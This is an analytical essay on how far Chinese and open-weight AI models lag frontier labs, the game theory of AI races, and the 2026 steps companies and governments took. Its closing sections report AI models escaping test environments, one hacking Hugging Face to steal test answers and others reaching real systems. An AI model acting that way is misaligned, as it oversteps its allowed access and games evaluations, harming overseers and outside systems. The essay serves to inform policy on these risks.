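Most estimates of the lag compare closed models, which companies offer only as a service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag from the date a public closed model first matched its score on a combined index. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag had been 64 days when Moonshot released the model on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out, so a single figure can easily be off by a month.

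Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The four-month lag equaled eight points on Epoch's capabilities index. If the leaders' pace tripled and rivals had to build their own version of the AI, the gap would grow to 24 points, slightly more than the difference between GPT-4o and o3. If rivals got the AI immediately, the gap would stay at eight points and they would reach each new level about 40 days after the leaders.

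These lags allow a rough check on the formulas. If the leaders' pace has doubled since late 2025, as METR thinks Anthropic's has, and rivals have shared the speed-up from the start, the lag should have halved. It has stayed at three or four months, as it would if the leaders' pace had doubled but rivals had to build their own AI, in which case the capability gap would have doubled. The check is weak because Raschka and Epoch AI used different indexes. A shared speed-up of 1.4, METR's figure for all developers' models, would have cut a three-month lag to about two months, a change too small to see in these data.

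The lag also depends on what the tests measure. scaling01 (2026) calculated in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Kimi K3, released in July, was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on an index weighted towards agents and short coding problems, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's index. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. Private tests probably better indicate how useful a model would be in a laboratory, because research also involves new problems.

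The lag is usually longer on cybersecurity than overall. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the best closed models. If the pace tripled and nothing was shared, that gap would become 18 to 21 months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, put the lag at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Its American counterpart, CAISI, found that the earlier GLM-5.2 had a shorter lag on cybersecurity, where it matched a closed model from February 2026, than overall, where it matched one from December 2025.

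Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios noted that only ten weeks later, Kimi K3 rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks. But scaling01 notes that none of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published for Kimi K3 tested cybersecurity, so those scores cannot show that Amodei was wrong. The later figure for GLM-5.3 is at the low end of Amodei's range.

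All these estimates measure the lag backwards, as the time since the leader was at the rival's present level. scaling01 also estimated how long Chinese companies would take to reach the leader's present level, forecasting that Moonshot and Z.ai would each match Anthropic's Mythos Preview almost nine months after its release. That wait is longer than the backward-looking lag because Anthropic's scores had been rising faster than theirs. After a speed-up, the backward-looking lag adjusts only gradually. If a rival is six months behind when both it and the leader triple their pace, it is immediately two months from the leader's present level, but the backward-looking lag takes two months to fall from six months to two.

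Leads among the top American companies are much shorter. scaling01 found that OpenAI and Anthropic were on almost the same path. If two companies are three weeks apart and each triples its pace without sharing the speed-up with the other, the gap between them equals only nine weeks of progress at the old pace.

### China's computing

The lag between the United States and China could also grow because Chinese companies have far fewer chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres has as much computing capacity as about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a range from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the Chinese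 centre will grow to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028. That is only a 1.7-fold increase in over a year, while leading developers have been tripling their computing annually.

A single site does not represent a whole country. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia. This exaggerates the gap between Chinese and American companies, because the Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips, some of them rented abroad or smuggled. Comparing companies directly is more relevant. *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined.

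If effective compute grows 9- to 27-fold a year, a company with a tenth of its rival's training compute and equally good methods would be 8 to 13 months behind. Most measured lags are shorter, so Chinese companies must be making up part of the difference by putting more of their chips into training, inventing efficient methods, or copying.

### What sets the rival's wait

The quickest legal route for a rival is to use the leader's AI. If the leader sells access, the rival's researchers can use it from the day it comes out, though the leader's own staff will have had it for longer. scaling01 notes that Anthropic employees could use a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Fable 5, a public model with almost the same score, came out on 9 June, so D was about three and a half months for an outside researcher. If the pace triples and the rival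 starts six months behind, the gap is 13 months and the lag is a little over four months.

Keeping a model internal or giving it only to selected customers lengthens the wait. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic at first limited Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which, like Mythos Preview, can build complete cyberattacks by itself. The paper's authors work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but Barry's figures point to a similar delay. Secrecy can also make published lags too short because, as Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

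A rival can also train its own model on the leader's outputs, which is called distillation. *Keeping up with the GPTs* estimates that this could cut the computing needed for training several-fold, though probably not tenfold. Distillation doesn't take much data either. About four billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 model, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. But much smaller models lose ability when trained this way, and the rival still needs its own reinforcement learning to make a model that reasons well in many settings.

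Recent Chinese models suggest that copying explains only part of their progress. Interconnects argues that distillation contributed relatively little to Kimi K3. American companies then tightened their defences against distillation, and Chinese developers released no flagship models for over two months. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, treats the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro in October as a counterexample to the claim that Chinese models depend on copying. It is only one example, and Moonshot could have collected data before the defences were tightened.

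Methods spread through publications, gossip and researchers who change jobs. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several companies followed within months. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Knowing that something works also helps, because a rival can then focus on reproducing it. But even a rival that learned a method at once might need about three months for a new training run. If the leader's pace had tripled, that delay alone would double a six-month gap.

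A rival that steals the weights gets a finished AI without the training run, so D is only the time it takes to steal the weights and get the AI running.

### The theft in *AI 2027*

In the scenario *AI 2027*, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses an AI called Agent-2 to triple the pace of its algorithmic progress in early 2027. OpenBrain decides to keep Agent-2 for research rather than release it. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, has been about six months behind, and China has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power.

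In February Chinese spies steal Agent-2. They use the credentials of an employee with legitimate access, take small pieces of the weights from 25 servers, and finish in under two hours. OpenBrain detects the transfer too late to stop it.

Tripling the pace of algorithmic progress, a software multiplier of three, makes overall progress only 2 to 2.3 times as fast. If DeepCent needs two months from Agent-2's arrival to steal it and get it running, the formulas give a gap of eight or nine months of progress at the old pace and a lag of about four months. If DeepCent had to build its own equivalent, the gap would be 12 to 14 months, so the theft saves it four or five months of old-pace progress. These figures are simplified because they ignore the research speed-up OpenBrain already had from earlier models and DeepCent's smaller supply of chips for running copies of Agent-2.

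The stolen model also goes out of date. By March OpenBrain has Agent-3, which makes its algorithmic progress four times as fast. If DeepCent were stuck with Agent-2, the gap would grow each year by another six to eight months of progress at the old pace. DeepCent could avoid this by stealing the next model too, but OpenBrain tightens its security after the first theft. Methods are harder to protect because many are simple enough to pass on in conversation, and in the scenario one spy keeps passing them on.

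The story illustrates how the value of stealing a model depends on the leader's decisions, though it cannot show how likely such a theft is. If OpenBrain had sold access to Agent-2 after two months and let DeepCent's researchers buy it, they could have had nearly the same speed-up without stealing anything.

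## Whether rivals would then take more risks

A company with a wide lead can spend months testing a model before releasing it, but a company whose rival is only weeks behind could lose first place by running the same tests. A speed-up that changes the gap between rivals can therefore change how careful they are, even if their attitudes to danger stay the same. Economists and philosophers have built several models of this choice. Nobody has fitted them to the behaviour of real companies, so they are more useful for showing which conditions matter than for predicting how much risk companies would take.

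### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from zero (no precautions) to one (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works as intended.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. When e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster, and when e is 0, the team does not mind who wins.

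Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by lowering its own safety to just under s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ, while letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). The second team will therefore undercut the leader if

s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e

The leader stays in front by setting its safety level to its lead divided by the enmity between teams (Δ/e), up to a maximum of one. With an enmity of one, a lead of 0.5 gives a 50 percent chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.1 gives a 90 percent chance. Two equally capable teams take no precautions. Lower enmity also reduces the risk. At an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.5 is enough for complete safety.

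Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know less about each other. Chance sets each team's capability somewhere between zero and a maximum, µ. If µ is one, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
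| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Teams are safest when they do not know even their own capability, because nobody can tell that a rival is close behind.

### An exclusive and a shared speed-up

The model does not include calendar time, but one can add it by treating Δ as the time the rival needs to catch up divided by the time that full precautions take. Suppose full precautions take 12 months, the rival is six months behind and enmity is one. The leader then has time for half of the precautions, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent.

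The table combines this rule with the earlier formulas for the gap between rivals. An AI that triples researchers' speed would bring the overall pace to roughly 1.5.

| Who has the AI | Pace 1.5, precautions still take 12 months | Pace 1.5, precautions speed up too | Pace 3, precautions still take 12 months | Pace 3, precautions speed up too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
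| The leader alone, for the past six months | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both, after the rival built its own | 50% | 25% | 50% | 0% |
| Both, from the same day | 67% | 50% | 83% | 50% |

If only the leader gets the speed-up, this race becomes safer because the leader gains time it can spend on precautions. If both companies get it on the same day, the race becomes more dangerous because the rival can now do the same amount of research in fewer months. The danger stays the same only if AI speeds up the precautions as much as the rest of the research. AI could speed up writing tests or searching a model for flaws that much, but probably not watching how a model behaves during a month of limited use.

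The model leaves out several things that could change these results. In the model, a given level of safety protects equally well however powerful the AI is. Only the winner can cause a disaster, so a desperate team in second place does no harm. Each team also chooses its level of safety once, so it cannot slow down later if its rival does.

### When rivals can respond to each other

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up or slow down at any time. Each company's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than the companies can. A disaster could permanently end both companies' profits, but only once the more capable company goes beyond what safety research can handle.

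The companies can race, which means always developing at top speed, or they can pace themselves and advance only as fast as safety research does. Either pattern is an equilibrium if neither company would gain by departing from it alone. Let α be the monthly rate at which a company's own progress at top speed raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of top speed. If the monthly risk of disaster above the safe level is constant, there are two cutoffs:

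- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting pacing is not, because the extra profits are worth the danger even when both companies race.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

Between the cutoffs, there are two equilibria: both companies pace, or both race. Both would be better off pacing, but a company that expects its rival to race will race too.

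Fudenberg and Koh fix top speed at one. If AI raises it to three for both companies, 1 − g becomes 3 − g in both formulas. Suppose that before the speed-up, a company's own progress raised its profits by 1 percent a month, its rival's progress lowered them by 0.6 percent, and safety research moved at half of top speed.

| | Only racing lasts if monthly risk is below | Constant racing ends if monthly risk is above |
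|---|---|---|
| Before the speed-up | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Companies triple their speed, safety research does not | 1% | 2.5% |
| Both triple their speed | 0.6% | 1.5% |

At a risk of 0.8 percent a month, these companies could pace themselves before the speed-up. Afterwards they can only race, unless safety research speeds up too. Even if it does, racing becomes possible again, because a month of racing brings three times the progress for the same risk. But if the risk grows as capability gets further ahead of safety, faster companies also reach the worst dangers sooner, which gives them a reason to hold back. The overall effect could go either way.

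Secrecy makes pacing harder. In one version of the model, a company's progress stays hidden until it deploys the new system, so a company that cheats can build a lead before its rival responds. If the risk is between the two cutoffs, the companies can keep pacing only if this delay is short enough. In the example above, a company that cheats for three and a half months gains 1.75 months of progress at the old top speed, but 8.75 months after the speed-up if safety research has stayed at its old speed. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, as METR did at Anthropic, could shorten the delay.

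Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model could not use it to cooperate. When companies can respond to what they see, each has a reason to slow down because it knows its rival will notice.

Risk-taking also depends on how much rivals trust each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study companies that can stop for good but suspect that their rival never will. If trust is low enough, they race until disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, they may stop at once or race to disaster. Faster monitoring does not always help, because it can tempt each company to wait until it sees the other stop. With very fast monitoring, stopping becomes possible again.

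### How strong the pressure might be

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the pressure to race. In the model, three companies start with an AI that automates machine learning engineering and race to build one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each decides how much of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. A disaster at any company destroys what all three stood to gain. Gan takes the starting figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, in which getting from the first AI to the second takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe.

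If the companies instead followed a common rule that maximised their joint gains, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6 percent. That rule is based only on the companies' own losses, so one that also included everyone else's losses could be stricter.

Gan measures the pressure by the reduction in cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly risks) that a company would require before accepting one more month of delay. A racing company would require a cut of 8.3 percentage points, while under the common rule a cut of 0.25 points would be enough.

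| What makes the company want to hurry | Cut in hazard it demands, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| It prefers to have the rewards sooner | 0.25 |
| It ignores the share of the added danger that falls on its rivals | 0.5 |
| It wants better odds of winning the commercial prize | 7.5 |

The last figure is not a measurement, because Gan first assumed that racing companies would spend half of their computing on research and then set the contest's strength to produce that choice. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be for companies to choose this, if the model's other assumptions were right.

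How much the contest adds to the chance of catastrophe also depends on which cause one removes first. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If companies already take full account of the danger they add, removing the contest closes only 39 percent of that gap. Neither cause has a fixed share because the two multiply each other. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the contest's shares fall to 69 and 20 percent.

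Faster AI progress would shorten the period, which could make delay less attractive in this model. Delay gives safety research more time but also prolongs exposure to dangerous systems that already exist. With an 18-month period, each month of delay lowers the hazard by 10.8 points through the first effect and raises it by 2.6 through the second. If the same total danger fits into nine months, the figures are 11.0 and 6.4, so the net benefit of a month's delay falls from about eight points to under five. Gan finds that companies then race faster if the prize depends on timing as strongly as before. This result depends on the total danger staying the same, which is questionable if a shorter period leaves less time for safety research.

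One company acting cautiously on its own lowers the risk much less than a rule that binds all three. If that company cuts its research to the level the rule would set, its two rivals reduce the share of their computing they spend on research only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent.

If companies shared every finding immediately, none could get ahead, which would remove the pressure to race. This is consistent with the earlier result that a shared AI can make a race more dangerous, because companies that use the same AI can still keep their discoveries to themselves and win by moving faster than the others.

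*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but whether this raises or lowers the risk depends on the number of firms. Beyond a critical number, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. Dividing the same total resources among more firms also shifts resources from safety towards speed. An AI that multiplies researchers' output resembles extra resources for every firm, so it could make AGI arrive sooner without necessarily making it more dangerous.

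### An experiment with paired players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a race game online. Each participant ran an imaginary company against one other participant's and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved the company forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved it one and a half steps and earned more points immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round.

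Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would behave more safely when the maximum risk was higher, but they found no significant difference between the groups facing maximum risks of 60 and 90 percent. A separate test of people's willingness to take risks did not predict their choices.

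The size of the prize may help explain why the risk mattered so little. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose safe development get 59 points each. If one of them chooses unsafe development once, that player wins the whole prize and can expect about 99 points, even with a maximum risk of 90 percent. But if both always choose unsafe development with the same maximum risk, each can expect only about seven points.

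Participants responded more clearly to their opponent's choices. When the players were level and a participant had just chosen safe development, the odds of the participant choosing unsafe development next were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just chosen it.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe development, the odds of an unsafe choice fell by about a quarter for each step a participant was ahead. This pattern was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among participants who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe opponent, the odds rose slightly with each step ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against treating the patterns as proof of cause and effect.

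If the pattern is real, an exclusive speed-up could give the leader more time for precautions while tempting the company behind to cut its own. Armstrong and colleagues leave out the effect on the company behind because they assume that only the winner can cause harm, but in practice a company in second place can also release a dangerous model. The pattern may not hold for companies, however, because the participants were playing for points, with no staff, regulators or reputation to consider, and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk.

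### Is there anything to win?

These models and the experiment all assume a prize for being ahead. Arbel and Tokson reject that assumption for the United States and China in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026). The space race ended when someone reached the Moon, but AI has no such finish line, because the loser can keep developing its own systems. They argue that a country could win for good only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening it into permanent submission. Leads can also be short-lived. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and DeepSeek followed with its own only four months later.

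In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) concludes that it makes no sense to give up lasting safeguards for an advantage that disappears within months. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months. Abiri adds that weaker rules leave a country more exposed to cyberattacks and biological weapons, whoever is ahead, so deregulation could harm the security it is supposed to protect.

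Mateusz, in a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, lists the claims someone has to accept before recommending a race for world dominance through AI. An AI that could provide such dominance must be possible, the United States must be able to build it soon enough, American dominance must be a good thing, and racing must still be the best plan after China reacts. Mateusz doubts that even a much stronger country could simply impose its will, since the United States failed to do so in Vietnam and Afghanistan. If neither side gains a decisive advantage, both could end up in a dangerous standoff with more powerful weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also argues that China does not yet seem intent on racing to superintelligence, so an American race could provoke China into joining one.

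A shared danger can make holding back rational even if there is a prize. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) considers two countries deciding whether to build superintelligence. Let W be the value of winning, D the harm if the winner loses control of its AI, and p the chance that this happens. If neither country builds it, both get zero. A country that builds it alone can expect (1 − p)W − pD, which is more than zero only if

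p < W / (W + D)

If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the cutoff is a 10 percent chance of losing control. Below that, each country gains by building regardless of what the other does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Above it, each prefers to hold back as long as the other does, but still builds if it expects the other to build. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. An agreement can then work if each side can check what the other is doing.

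If a speed-up leaves safety research behind, p rises and holding back becomes more attractive. But a speed-up can also make winning more valuable. If W doubles, the cutoff rises from 10 to 18 percent, so at a risk of 15 percent, countries that could have trusted each other to keep an agreement would now have a reason to break it.

People who take the race seriously expect the value of winning to rise in this way. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in 2024 that being months behind "could mean being permanently left behind". Arbel and Tokson accept that recursive self-improvement is the best argument for expecting a lasting lead, but they doubt it will be strong enough to produce one, because returns usually diminish and electricity and chips will run short. They expect a competitor to catch up soon after its own systems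 begin to improve themselves.

This answer holds if the multiplier stays constant or fades. If it keeps growing, a rival can stay only a few months behind while the gap in capability becomes much larger. Past examples of fast copying are then less reassuring, because a four-month lag at several times the 2024 pace represents far more progress than it did in 2024. Diffusion does not necessarily make companies careful either, since rivals in the model by Armstrong and colleagues take the greatest risks when they are closely matched.

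*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects different views on how dangerous a fast race would be. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period of uncertainty about what rivals can do, so a faster and more open race could be more stable. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety. A large difference in capability may still not be decisive between states with nuclear weapons. James Fearon argues that even AGI could not reliably destroy a rival's nuclear forces in a first strike, because the defender can use decoys, move its weapons and keep them off computer networks, and the attacker could never test the plan under real conditions.

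Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that governments act on what they believe a technology can do. A government that wrongly expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage within months might abandon its precautions, or attack before that happens.

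## What companies and governments did as the speed-up arrived

Even allowing for exaggeration in Anthropic's staff surveys, labour uplift at the company probably passed three during 2026, so the year is a partial test of how a race responds to faster research. Some of the steps companies and governments took look like harder racing and others look like restraint, and often the same company did both. Promises are easy to make, so it matters which steps changed anyone's behaviour and whether faster research prompted them.

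### Quick releases and hidden models

Google DeepMind released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* by the testing company Artificial Analysis (November 2026). The count overstates the pace of research, because the last two came out three weeks apart and both belonged to the Gemini 4 generation. Companies also release models quickly to win customers, with or without a research speed-up.

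Some of the strongest models stayed inside the companies. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that one was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and the other a more capable research system that OpenAI had never meant to release. An internal model can speed up its developer's research while rivals wait for something similar. But developers also hold back models that are dangerous, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, so an unreleased model can be a sign of either racing or caution.

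Anthropic's redactions from METR's assessment are easier to interpret, because the company made them to avoid speeding up its competitors.

OpenAI asked for rules while pursuing the speed-up. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September, calls for shared global standards and lists an automated AI researcher under the first of the company's three goals. OpenAI wants to use this researcher to work on alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend. But the company had become more cautious about full automation. In 2025 it aimed to have a fully autonomous researcher by March 2028, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. Altman and Pachocki later wrote that by then AI might do a significant fraction of the research together with people.

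### The case for a longer American lead

In May, three weeks before it called for a way to slow down, Anthropic published *2028* (2026), which recommends policies that could extend the United States' lead over China to 12 to 24 months by 2028.

The argument is that a company with more chips can run more experiments and find better methods. As AI does more of the research, those methods also help build the next AI sooner, so an advantage in chips grows into a lasting advantage in AI. Anthropic thinks Chinese companies have stayed close by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and training on the outputs of American models. It wants the government to close these routes soon, partly because AI is being used in AI research.

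Anthropic also argues that a long lead would make AI safer. It says that if Chinese companies were level or just behind, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release models without enough testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate them. The model by Armstrong and colleagues supports this for a race with one clear leader. But OpenAI and Anthropic were on almost the same path in 2026, and a two-year lead over China would give neither company extra time in its race with the other. Anthropic also competes with the companies it wants to restrict, so it has a commercial interest in the policy.

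Chips are the main tool for extending the lead. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, the United States produces 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China but has access to only about ten times as much. IFP attributes the smaller advantage in access to approved sales to China, smuggling, chips that foundries may be making for Chinese front companies, and computing rented in other countries. The White House has said that Moonshot used a cloud service to train Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand.

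In January the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to close the rental route, but by May the Senate had not passed the bill. The government later acted by regulation, and since 19 November it has required a licence for advanced chips if they are for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, November 2026). Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, November 2026). If the interval grew from six months to 12, Moonshot's newest model would be six months old on average instead of three. This would add three months to Moonshot's average lag behind the leaders, even if each new model was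 as close to them on release day as before.

The rule is the most concrete racing measure of the year because it could directly slow a rival. But American chip controls began several years ago, when AI could do little research, so the speed-up cannot have originally prompted them. The government has also approved sales of powerful chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China, which does not fit a policy of seeking the longest possible lead.

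### Calls for a way to slow down

On 4 June Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development because AI research is increasingly automated. A meaningful pause would need several leading companies, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and check that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic pointed out that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that a company that secretly continued could take the lead. Anthropic could pause alone immediately, but it argued that this would mostly change which company led.

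In *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter published at the end of July, employees of the leading companies asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research, which means deliberately limiting its speed. The letter had 1,224 signatures at first and later more than 1,300. The signers explained that companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities might improve too fast for people to understand or control. They added that competitive pressure discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

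The letter does not call for a slowdown now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signers, told Nolan that they did not want a pause. Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, all signed. On the day of publication, about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google's AI staff, according to a count quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* by Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi. SpaceX, which develops AI through the former xAI, was conspicuously absent.

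OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman says he has talked to White House officials about the need to pace development, and that OpenAI helped shape the letter's wording.

The calls grew more urgent in September. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Pachocki's view that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Amodei also called for a slower pace, and Altman supported the idea. In a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws asked the companies to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately. Unlike the employees, who had asked the government to prepare the tools, these lawmakers wanted the companies to begin by themselves.

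### What companies and the government held back

In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources towards safety, but only after security failures in which its models escaped.

OpenAI paused training again in September. According to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in a Beijing business newspaper, an agent searching for information on 20 September found a gap in its isolated test environment and reached a public chatbot outside. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers stepped in three minutes later. The company then stopped training and evaluating its newest models, and said it would abandon the training run in which the escape happened and start a new one. ChatGPT and other products kept running. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training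 a second time*, points out that the security upgrades OpenAI made after the first escape had not been enough.

OpenAI said the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). But by the end of November the company had released GPT-6.2 and had a stronger model in reserve, so the pause probably did not delay it by many months.

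Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused non-essential training, 北京商报 reports. A review of more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs had found three incidents in which Claude models got out of test environments and reached real systems.

The US government held back models as well. Nolan reports that export controls made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unavailable for several weeks, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and restrict access to parts of it. Officials were worried about what the models could do, not how fast research was going. Delaying a public release also doesn't necessarily slow the developer, whose staff may still be able to use the model.

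### Limits, audits and declarations

On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Their reason, given in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, is to keep humans in control, which is broader than concern about faster research. They also argue that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to companies that broke the rules.

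OpenAI suggested pretraining loss as a shared measure. Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's figures and an offer to collaborate, and wrote that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. But Kaplan argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. For example, a limit on loss that allowed GPT-4o would also have allowed the far more capable o3.

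On 29 September, President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. These measures do not limit the pace of AI development, though audits could make a future limit easier to enforce.

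Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026). The United States and China, the main countries in the race, did not sign, and neither did Google and Meta, two of the largest American developers.

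The table sorts the main steps by whether anyone had acted by early December and whether faster AI research was a stated reason.

| | Harder racing | Restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Said, with faster research as a reason | Anthropic's case for a 12- to 24-month lead | Anthropic's June call, the employees' letter, Kaplan's reply |
| Said, for broader or other reasons | | Altman and Brockman's limits, the White House accord, the Paris Call |
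| Done, with faster research as a reason | Anthropic's redactions | Anthropic gave METR access and published measures of its pace |
| Done, for broader or other reasons | The rule on rented chips, quick releases | OpenAI's two pauses, Anthropic's move of engineers, US restrictions on models |

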